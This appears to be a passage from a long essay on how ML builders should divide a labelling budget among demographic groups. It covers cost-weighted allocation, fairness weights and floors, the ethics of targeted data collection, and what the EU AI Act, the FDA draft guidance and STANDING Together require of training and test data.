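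The Framingham Heart Study is an example of how data can change how well a model works for a group. Its original participants were nearly all white, and the formula researchers derived from them predicted heart disease inaccurately in other populations. Borza and colleagues describe how later researchers kept the same risk factors but re-estimated their weights from more diverse participants, after which the predictions were about equally good across racial groups. More diverse data could correct the formula because it already used the right risk factors and only their weights were wrong for some groups.

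Balancing can also stop a model from relying on a misleading shortcut. If most malignant lesions in a dataset come from one clinic and most benign ones from another, a model could learn to recognise the clinic instead of the disease. Adding benign lesions from the first clinic and malignant ones from the second makes this shortcut useless, because it balances the combinations of group and answer (here, clinic and diagnosis). Buying more images from the second clinic in its usual proportions could leave the shortcut intact. Alloula and colleagues cite several studies in which simple rebalancing made results much fairer, including work on shortcuts of this kind.

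Changing the group mix has less consistent effects when the same model already suits both groups or when something other than the amount of data limits performance. In the intensive-care data, Borza and colleagues equalised results for the two age groups by changing the mix, but no mix did this for ethnicity or gender. On the Adult income data, changing the shares of men and women, or of racial or age groups, had little effect unless a group's share was near 0% or 100%, which is consistent with the five-dataset experiments described earlier.

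Borza and colleagues explain this by how hard each group is to learn. In their simple model with one input, the expected difference in error between two groups is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left(\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{n_0}} - \frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\right),$$

where $\sigma_g$ measures how noisy the group's labels are. Equal results require $n_0/n_1 = \sigma_0^2/\sigma_1^2$. If one group's labels are three times as noisy, it needs nine times as many examples, or 900 out of 1,000. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that enough data would remove the whole difference, which irreducible noise can prevent.

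On the Adult data, improving the model helped more than changing the mix. Borza and colleagues used classifiers made of many decision trees and increased the number and depth of the trees. This generally reduced the differences between men and women and improved overall accuracy, although the most complex versions did somewhat worse overall. If the gap is the same at every mix, a few days of work on the model may help more than another round of labelling.

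### What should a builder do with the budget?

If the mix hardly matters, the builder should buy the cheapest good labels. In the earlier example, minority labels cost 4 dollars and majority labels cost 1 dollar, so 1,000 dollars buys either 200 of each or 1,000 majority labels. If both kinds are equally useful to both groups and error falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the larger dataset reduces this part of the error from 5.0% to 3.2% for both groups.

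The labels don't have to be equally useful for this to work. Suppose a majority label helps the minority group $t$ times as much as a minority label does. A dollar buys one majority label or a quarter of a minority label, so spending it on majority labels helps the minority more whenever $t$ is above 0.25. In general, the threshold is the cheap label's price divided by the expensive label's price. With equal prices the threshold is 1, so other labels are a better buy for a group only if they are more useful to it than its own.

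To be good, cheap data should be correctly labelled, contain both positive and negative cases, and come from a variety of places. The SONIC images were of little use for the other studies despite their number, and in Togo, buying the cheapest survey labels first produced a worse map.

The builder should first use the data budget on groups that the model represents differently. This may mean balancing X-ray views before balancing patients' sex, as Alloula and colleagues suggest. To find these groups, the builder can run a small labelled sample from each group through the model and compare its representations of cases with the same label. A random split of the same size shows how much difference to expect by chance. The builder should run this test on the model they plan to fine-tune, because the general radiology models separated patients by age and sex more than the specialised X-ray model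 did.

Stopping purchases of a group's data because of this measurement alone would be unwise. A more direct check is to fine-tune the model once with none of the group's examples and once with a moderate share, keeping the total the same, and test both versions on that group. Each training run in the experiments by Alloula and colleagues took about an hour on one graphics processor, so repeating each version several times could cost much less than a round of labelling. The builder still has to pay for enough test examples from the expensive group to see the difference. One hospital's test set would be expected to contain seven Black patients, too few to reliably detect even a ten-point drop in accuracy.

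## Is it fair to buy less data from groups that cost more?

The best-average allocation in the satellite example includes no images from Country 3, mainly because they cost twice as much as images from any other country. That looks unfair if the images are expensive because earlier builders ignored the country. But a builder who disregards cost ends up with a smaller dataset, which can also hurt the group whose data is expensive. Whether it does depends largely on how well other groups' data can replace that group's own.

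### How neglect makes labels expensive

One argument against buying less data from groups that cost more is that their higher prices can result from past choices about which groups to invest in. *Structural Silence* (2026) argues that Bengali lacks a dataset for programming education because funders, journals and researchers directed resources to other languages for years.

Past neglect can also raise the price of each new label. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) draws on interviews with people who build tools to detect harmful posts in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Language-identification software often confuses posts mixing Tamil and English with posts mixing Kannada or Telugu and English, so Tamil teams spend part of their labelling budget checking by hand which language a post is in. A Quechua researcher relies on volunteers, so labelling takes months.

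People who can do the work are also scarce. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) reports that of 2,144 African languages, at least 150 have some speech recognition, 64 are in a major benchmark and 20 are in a regional language model.

A language with little data gets poor tools, which make its labels expensive, so a builder who divides the budget by cost buys few of them and the language stays short of data. Others' neglect of the language already puts its speakers at a disadvantage, and buying less because of the resulting high price adds to it.

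Following cost also gives the builder less reason to bring the price down. Suppose someone could halve the price of Country 3's images to 1 dollar. A builder committed to equal sampling would get the same 800 images for 200 dollars less. A builder who maximises the average would gain only 0.24 points, about what an extra 23 dollars would have bought, even though Country 3's own score would rise from 17.3 to 23.1. (This and the other calculations for the four countries are worked from the formula of Cai and colleagues. They are not results from the paper.)

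The interviews are good evidence that this loop exists, but they don't show how much of any price difference it explains. Some groups would be expensive to reach anyway, because they are small or live far apart.

### When ignoring cost hurts the expensive group

At 2 dollars an image, equal sampling raises Country 3's score from 17.3 to 19.5. But once its images cost more than about 3.33 dollars, Country 3 gains more if the builder spends the money on images from other countries, because those cost 1 dollar each and help it 0.3 times as much as its own.

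At 5 dollars, equal sampling would buy 125 images from each country and give Country 3 a score of 15.4. Buying no images from Country 3 would raise its score to 17.3 and improve every other country's score too, so equal sampling at that price would produce worse maps even for the country it is meant to treat fairly.

This reply holds only to the extent that data from one group improves results for another. If images from other countries didn't help Country 3 at all, it would score zero without its own data. In the earlier speech example, an hour of English audio takes an eighth of the labour of an hour of Bambara, so collecting English would be the better use of labour for Bambara speakers only if an hour of it helped them more than an eighth as much as an hour of Bambara.

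Marivate argues that early researchers on neglected languages rarely questioned whether transfer could replace investment in each language. The survey cites a 2022 test in which models did little better than guessing in most Indigenous American languages when they had no training examples for the task in those languages. That result is dated because today's models are much stronger, but a builder still shouldn't assume that transfer will be large.

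### Do weights, logarithms and floors help?

A builder who wants to account for cost without abandoning Country 3 could give its score more weight, use a utility that favours improving low scores, or set a minimum. The table shows the results of these options with the original prices and a budget of 1,000 dollars.

| Remedy | Images from Countries 1, 2, 3, 4 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Average |
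|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |
| Weight of 4 on Country 3 | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |
| Logarithmic utility | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |
| At least 100 images from Country 3 | 400, 0, 100, 400 | 23.5 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 20.4 |
| At least 200 images from Country 3 | 300, 0, 200, 300 | 21.2 | 15.5 | 19.5 | 21.2 | 19.4 |
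| A score of at least 18 everywhere | 335, 210, 60, 335 | 22.7 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 22.7 | 20.4 |

The best allocation includes no images from Country 3 until that country's weight is about 4.1 times that of each other country. If one dollar moves from Country 1 to Country 3, Country 3 gains half a local image but loses transfer worth 0.3 of an image, so its score rises by 0.0058. The other three scores fall by a total of 0.0239, which is 4.1 times as much.

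Cai and colleagues use a weight of 1.5 for the group they want to prioritise in both of their examples. Here, that weight would still leave Country 3 with no images. Past the threshold, its allocation rises quickly. At a weight of 4 the budget buys no images from Country 3, at 4.8 it buys about 100, and at 5.5 it buys about 200, as many as under equal sampling. Yet few people could say whether they care 4 or 5.5 times as much about one country's maps.

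Adding up the logarithms of the scores doesn't change the number of images bought from each country here, even though it gives more weight to gains where scores are low. A point in Country 3 counts only about 1.5 times as much as a point in Country 1. Country 2 scores as low as Country 3, so its points get the same extra weight, and its images are cheaper.

A more steeply curved utility would bring in Country 2 before Country 3. One standard family of utilities sums $M_k^{1-\rho}/(1-\rho)$, where a larger $\rho$ means more concern for low scores and the limit at $\rho = 1$ gives the logarithm. The best allocation starts to include Country 2 when $\rho$ passes about 2.2, and Country 3 only when it passes about 6.3. More concern for the worse-off therefore doesn't guarantee that an expensive group will get any data.

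A floor, or minimum number of images, can protect one neglected group partly at the expense of another. A floor of 100 guarantees Country 3 some data and raises its score from 17.3 to 18.4, but it lowers the average from 21.4 to 20.4 and Country 2's score from 17.3 to 16.4. Country 2 has no images of its own, so its score falls when the total number of images shrinks.

A floor on scores avoids this. Requiring a score of at least 18 in every country lowers average performance by almost the same amount as a floor of 100 images, but Country 2 scores 18.0 instead of 16.4. However, the builder needs to know the learning curves to plan for a floor on scores. If the builder can't estimate them, a floor on images for every group is a reasonable fallback because it doesn't require them.

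### Who should set the weights?

Choosing weights means deciding whose results matter, so it isn't purely technical. Weighting groups by population gives every person equal influence, while weighting groups equally gives people in smaller groups more. Extra weight can also make up for a group's past exclusion, and Cai and colleagues point out that this group doesn't have to be the one the model performs worst on.

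If a company sets the weights alone, it may give more weight to groups that bring in more revenue. A former Meta employee interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* said the company's trust and safety team put the United States first because most revenue came from Western markets. Marivate wants communities to have a real say in how others represent and assess their languages.

Asking people is feasible. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did so for a similar problem, in which a court has a limited budget for free rides to hearings. In their imaginary city, Black residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. The plan that produces the most extra appearances, 730, gives about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half the rides produces 710 extra appearances.

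Only 19% of the 144 Americans surveyed chose the most efficient plan. The most popular choice divided the rides in proportion to the population, which was half Black and half White, and the average answer gave Black residents 55% of the rides. Many people are evidently willing to give up some efficiency so that a group doesn't lose out because it is expensive to serve.

But balance reduced the total by only 20 appearances out of 730 in that example, or less than 3%. Equal sampling lowers the average score by 12% in the four-country case, and the respondents might have answered differently if the loss had been that large. Rides also differ from labels, because a person either gets a ride or doesn't, while a group can benefit from labels collected elsewhere. A survey about data should therefore show people each group's predicted score as well as its number of labels.

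### Checking someone else's allocation

An outsider may disagree with the builder's priorities. Cai and colleagues propose that an auditor write down a utility $\tilde{U}$ of their own and estimate

$$\max_n \tilde{U}(n) - \tilde{U}(n_{\text{chosen}}),$$

where the maximum covers every allocation the budget allows. The result is how much the auditor's utility falls short of the best achievable. For an auditor who cares about the plain average, equal sampling has a gap of 2.6 points in the four-country example. Cai and colleagues read a large gap as a sign that the builder and the auditor have different preferences. It could also mean that they agree and the builder planned badly.

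A small gap can also be misleading. Suppose the auditor gives Country 3 five times the weight of each of the other countries. The auditor's ideal allocation would include about 130 images from Country 3, but the (500, 0, 0, 500) allocation falls short of it by only 0.08 points on a weighted average of about 19.4. An auditor who looked only at the gap would pass a dataset with no images from the country they care about most. It would be better to report each group's score and number of labels alongside the gap.

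The audit also relies on today's prices. If neglect made Country 3's images expensive, the gap won't reflect that, because the audit considers only what the budget can buy at those prices. Repeating the calculation with a lower price would show how much performance each country loses because of the high price. And the auditor needs a learning curve for every group, which is hardest to estimate for a group with no data.

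### Later models, testing and cheaper labels

The utility so far covers only one model. Cai and colleagues suggest that if others will reuse the data, the utility could also include the data's value for training future models. This would favour Country 3 if later builders will need its images and would otherwise struggle to find any. It wouldn't always do so, since they can reuse images from Country 1 as well.

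The case for buying test data is stronger. Transfer can improve a model for a group that has no local labels, but the builder needs labels from Country 3 to check how well the model works there. Without them, the predicted score of 17.3 is only a guess based on transfer. Rolf and colleagues note that an overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups when the test data aren't diverse.

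Testing is expensive for a small project. A hundred test images from Country 3 would cost 200 dollars, a fifth of the budget, and would measure an accuracy of 80% only to within about 8 points either way. Marivate describes methods that need fewer labels because they pick out the most informative test examples. But these methods need an initial pool of labelled examples, which the most neglected languages often lack. Sharing the cost of a test set between several projects may make more sense.

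The same goes for lowering the price of labels. A builder who has $1,000 and wants to maximise the average has little reason to spend more than about $22 on halving Country 3's price. A funder behind fifty such projects could justify spending about fifty times as much, and more if it cares about Country 3 in particular. Marivate calls for long-term funding of local experts and community-owned infrastructure instead of one-off labelling campaigns. *Structural Silence* adds that journals and conferences should credit dataset building in neglected languages as much as they do in other languages.

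Investing in better tools and trained annotators seems the best answer to the objection about neglect, because it could make the group's labels cheaper for everyone who needs them later. A builder who buys a fixed share of expensive labels for every model, or who lets cost set the share, is treating the high price as permanent. Better software may already have reduced the labour needed to transcribe Bambara. But a builder could use the promise of future tools as an excuse to collect nothing now, so anyone who takes this route should still collect a minimum amount of data from the group.

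### When being sampled is the burden

So far, we have treated collecting more data from a group as a benefit to that group. But it may also burden the people who supply the data in ways that the builder's budget leaves out.

In 2019, Google was collecting face scans for the Pixel 4 phone's face-unlock feature. According to Android Authority, the company said it wanted the feature to protect as wide a range of people as possible. Former contractors said that a staffing firm, Randstad, had employed them to find people with darker skin and offer them $5 gift cards. In accounts collected in *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2019), they said they were told to approach homeless people, who were unlikely to talk to the media. Some workers called the scan a "selfie game" or rushed people through the consent form. The city of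 Atlanta demanded an explanation (11Alive, *Atlanta demands Google explain 'profoundly alarming' report*), and Google later suspended the project.

The aim was defensible, because a phone that fails to recognise dark-skinned owners, or unlocks for the wrong person, gives them a worse and less secure product. After researchers exposed high error rates in commercial face analysis, companies collected more data from the affected groups. Refusing to do so would have left those errors in place, and Rolf and colleagues note that the added data often raised overall accuracy as well.

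The alleged methods show what can go wrong when a builder needs many examples from one group and wants them cheaply. The cost was low, at five dollars per face, partly because the workers reportedly sought out people with little power to refuse. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) uses the term "manufactured consent" for cases where people formally agree without a meaningful choice. The people who take on the privacy risk may also not be the ones who benefit, since a homeless man in Atlanta was unlikely to buy a Pixel 4.

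Fair pay and honest consent would deal with much of this, but they would make labels more expensive. A builder who follows cost would then buy fewer of them, which brings back the first objection. A builder can avoid this by making fair treatment a condition of collecting any data, and then deciding how much the group's results are worth, given what fairly collected labels cost.

Some critics object to the system itself, no matter how much the builder pays for data. Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition* quotes Malkia Devich Cyril of the racial justice group MediaJustice, who argues that nobody should aim to make face recognition more accurate for black and brown people while police and counter-terrorism agencies can use it against them. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) lists racialised minorities and migrants among the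 groups more exposed to surveillance, poor system performance and other harms from AI. Collecting their data may improve the system's performance for them but also expose them to more surveillance.

This is a limit of the utility approach, which gives every group a weight of zero or more and so assumes that better performance never harms a group. That assumption is reasonable for deforestation maps and for unlocking one's own phone, but much less so for a system that identifies people in a crowd. Cai and colleagues accept that their method may not apply to policing data, or where privacy matters more than performance, and suggest synthetic data or a different type of model instead. Neither would address Cyril's objection, which is to the accuracy itself, however the builder achieves it.

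Targeted collection can also fail because the labels are wrong. An industry practitioner interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* said their company had asked Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they didn't understand. A Tamil researcher said gig workers, who are usually men, would mark comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as harmless. The researcher's own team included survivors of harassment, who recognised such comments as part of it. Either group of annotators could meet a minimum of 100 labels, so a minimum doesn't ensure that the labels are right.

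## What do laws and official guidance ask of training data?

Three prominent texts could limit how builders choose weights and minimums for each group: the EU's AI Act, draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and a set of recommendations on health data called STANDING Together. They mostly call for builders to show that their data suit the people the model will serve. None requires equal sampling, exact population proportions or equal performance.

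Suppose a builder is training a model to recognise malignant skin lesions. People with dark skin make up 5% of the patients who will use it, but the builder deliberately takes 20% of the 5,000 training images from this group. The builder could probably comply with all three texts, though each would require some extra work.

| | EU AI Act, Article 10 | FDA draft guidance | STANDING Together |
|---|---|---|---|
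| Status in December 2026 | Law, but not yet applicable | Non-binding draft | Voluntary |
| Who it addresses | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices | Creators and users of health datasets |
| Data covered | Training, validation and test | Training and test | Training and test |
| Fixed group proportions? | No | No | No |
| Justification of the data? | Yes, including any gaps | Yes, including representativeness | Yes, including the sampling strategy |
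| Results by group? | "When appropriate", under Article 13 | Yes, for subgroups chosen in advance | Yes, with margins of error |

### The EU AI Act

Under Article 10, the data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors "in view of the intended purpose". They must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people the system is meant to be used on. Providers must assess whether they have enough suitable data, check for biases that could endanger health or lead to illegal discrimination, and identify any gaps.

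"Representative" can mean a miniature of the population or coverage of every relevant group. The word "sufficiently" and the link to a purpose seem to fit coverage better. The builder could argue that the model needs 1,000 images of dark skin to work for those patients, and that the 250 in a proportional sample would be too few. No court has settled this, but extra images of a rare group seem unlikely by themselves to make a dataset insufficiently representative.

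The content of those images is a bigger risk. If they all came from a cancer clinic, malignant lesions would be far too common among them, and the statistical properties might be inappropriate however many images there were. Leaving the group out of training would also be harder to defend, because the builder would have to show that the model can learn enough about darker skin from images of lighter skin.

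These requirements don't apply yet. The original deadlines were August 2026 for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it came into force on 27 July 2026. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The skin-lesion model would probably be a medical device, so the later date would apply.

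Danish Standards adds that the delay was partly to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that will turn the legal requirements into concrete procedures. Those standards could make "sufficiently representative" more specific, so a builder who starts collecting data now can't be sure what will count as enough in 2028.

The amendment may also make it easier to measure results by group, which requires the builder to know each patient's group. EU privacy law gives special protection to data about ethnicity and health, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing some data to detect bias.

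### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), on what manufacturers should include when they apply to sell a device that uses AI. The draft is labelled "non-binding" and "not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

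According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient*, also published on Mondaq, the draft recommends that manufacturers explain how they collected, labelled and stored both the training and test data, how they established the right answers, and how representative the data are. They should also describe how they cleaned the training data, but leave the test data uncleaned. Leaving it uncleaned makes sense for skin photos, because a model tested only on sharp, well-lit images may do worse in an ordinary clinic.

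The test data should come from different sites than the training data, and the manufacturer should plan its subgroup analyses before seeing the results. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers should also publish information about the datasets, including demographic characteristics, in the public summary of their application.

The 20% share would not be a problem for the builder as long as the application explained it. Testing could be more of an obstacle. If 5% of patients at the new sites have dark skin, the builder would have to go through about 2,000 patients' records to find 100 of them.

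A builder might also want to keep adding images from the worst-served group after the model is on sale. The FDA covers planned changes in a separate, final guidance document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In its first application, a manufacturer describes future updates and how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new application for each one. This could suit adaptive allocation if the builder can specify the updates well enough in advance.

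### STANDING Together

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) makes the recommendations that deal most directly with sampling. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the 29 recommendations, of which 18 are for people who create datasets and 11 are for people who use them to build or test models. The recommendations are voluntary, although regulators and funders can make them compulsory.

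A dataset's creator should explain the sampling strategy, the reasons for it and its likely effect on the mix of groups. The model's builder should ensure that the intended patients are "appropriately represented". The builder should also identify in advance which groups are at risk of worse results and include them where possible. If any of these groups are under-represented, the builder should report this, with the reasons and a plan to deal with the consequences.

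The builder should report the model's performance for each of these groups alongside its overall performance, and say how uncertain the figures are. Another recommendation is to document the aim and method of anything the builder does to change performance between groups on purpose. This seems to include oversampling patients with dark skin to improve the model's results for them. Alderman and colleagues do not endorse or recommend such fairness methods, because research on their validity is still under way.

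The skin-lesion builder could follow all of these recommendations without changing the dataset. So could a builder with hardly any images of dark skin, by admitting the shortage, explaining it and planning how to manage the risk. The recommendations would help a hospital recognise that the second builder's model is a poor choice for its patients, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to build a better one.

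### Why test data need every group

Other groups' data can help train a model for patients with dark skin, but it can't be used to measure how well the model works for those patients, as with Country 3 in the satellite case. Alderman and colleagues similarly write that under-representation in training data can make a model less accurate and less stable for a group, while under-representation in test data makes its measured performance for that group less certain.

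If a model's error rate for a group is $e$ and the builder tests it on $m$ randomly chosen cases from that group, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{m}}.$$

If the measured error rate is 10% on 100 test cases, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 16%. With 1,000 cases, the margin is about 2 points.

This formula doesn't include the group's share of the population, so a group that makes up 5% of patients needs as many test cases as one that makes up 95%, if the builder wants to measure both equally well and their error rates are similar. If 5% of patients have dark skin, a representative test set of 1,000 patients would include only 50 of them, and the margin of error for that group would be about 8 points. A representative test set would need 20,000 patients to include 1,000 with dark skin. Equal sampling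 is therefore often a better rule for test data than for training data.

To get the overall error rate from an equal test set, the builder has to weight each group's error rate by its share of patients, as in the body mass index example. Suppose 5% of patients have dark skin, and the model is wrong about 20% of them and 10% of everyone else. The raw error rate on the test set would be 15%, but the rate among actual patients would be 10.5%.

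Even 100 test cases may be too few to reveal the most serious mistakes, which are missed malignant lesions. If one lesion in ten is malignant, only about ten of the 100 will be. A model that misses a quarter of malignant lesions would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The builder needs enough malignant lesions from each group as well as enough patients.

### Should the law fix a sampling rule?

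Cai and colleagues warn against writing inflexible sampling rules into future legal requirements for representative data, because such rules can fail to account for how the data affect the model's performance. They cite the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which would have required data to be "representative" and "complete". The final wording is softer, requiring data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete. Neither version specifies what proportion of the data should come from each group.

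The skin-lesion case shows what a stricter law could do. The table uses the earlier power law, assuming that both groups are equally hard to learn and that error falls with the square root of a group's own data, and shows only the part of the error that depends on the mix.

| Rule for 5,000 training images | Images of dark skin | Error: dark skin | Error: other patients | Average over patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
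| Exact population proportions | 250 | 6.3% | 1.5% | 1.69% |
| The builder's choice | 1,000 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 1.66% |
| Equal numbers | 2,500 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.00% |

A law that required exact proportions would forbid the builder's dataset, even though that dataset halves this part of the error for patients with dark skin and slightly lowers the average. A law that required equal numbers from each group would reduce those patients' error further but raise the average by 20%. Some people would accept that trade, but a law would impose it on every model, including those with very different learning curves and costs.

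Still, fixed rules are easy for a regulator to check, because an inspector only has to count the images in each group. To check an allocation based on learning curves, the inspector would have to judge whether the curves are right and whether the builder's priorities are reasonable. An auditor who measures the gap between the chosen allocation and a better one has to make the same judgments.

Flexible rules also give a builder more room to rationalise a cheap dataset. Small pilots can favour very different mixes, as they did for the book reviews, so a builder could defend almost any mix by running several pilots and reporting only the most convenient one. A fixed quota leaves less room for argument, but a builder can still game it. For example, the builder could fill a quota for dark skin with near-identical photos of benign lesions from a single clinic, or define the groups so broadly that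 the worst-served patients are counted in a larger category.

A vague standard can also be expensive to follow. Regulators and others who helped develop STANDING Together said it was hard to know where to set the threshold for acceptable practice. Alderman and colleagues chose principles over fixed targets and want builders to write a considered response to each item instead of ticking yes or no. They acknowledge that this takes time and money, which small teams may struggle to find, so a small team might prefer to be told how many images to collect.

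Simple rules make the most sense when nobody knows how the data will be used. A public library of skin images might later train models for Norway, Nigeria and a phone app, so its creator can't specify a single utility or target population. Cai and colleagues accept that rules such as a minimum for every group are often useful here. They object to using them for a specific, well-defined task, where the builder can do better by estimating what the data will achieve.

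If a regulator wants a number that is easy to check, a minimum number of test cases per group is easier to justify than a fixed share of the training data. Testing on 1,000 cases gives a smaller margin of error than testing on 100, whatever the model's learning curve. Under such a rule, the builder could choose the training mix but would have to publish how well the model works for each group. The minimum would need exceptions for very rare groups and diseases, where 1,000 cases may not exist. It would also need rules about where the cases come from, so that builders couldn't choose easy ones.
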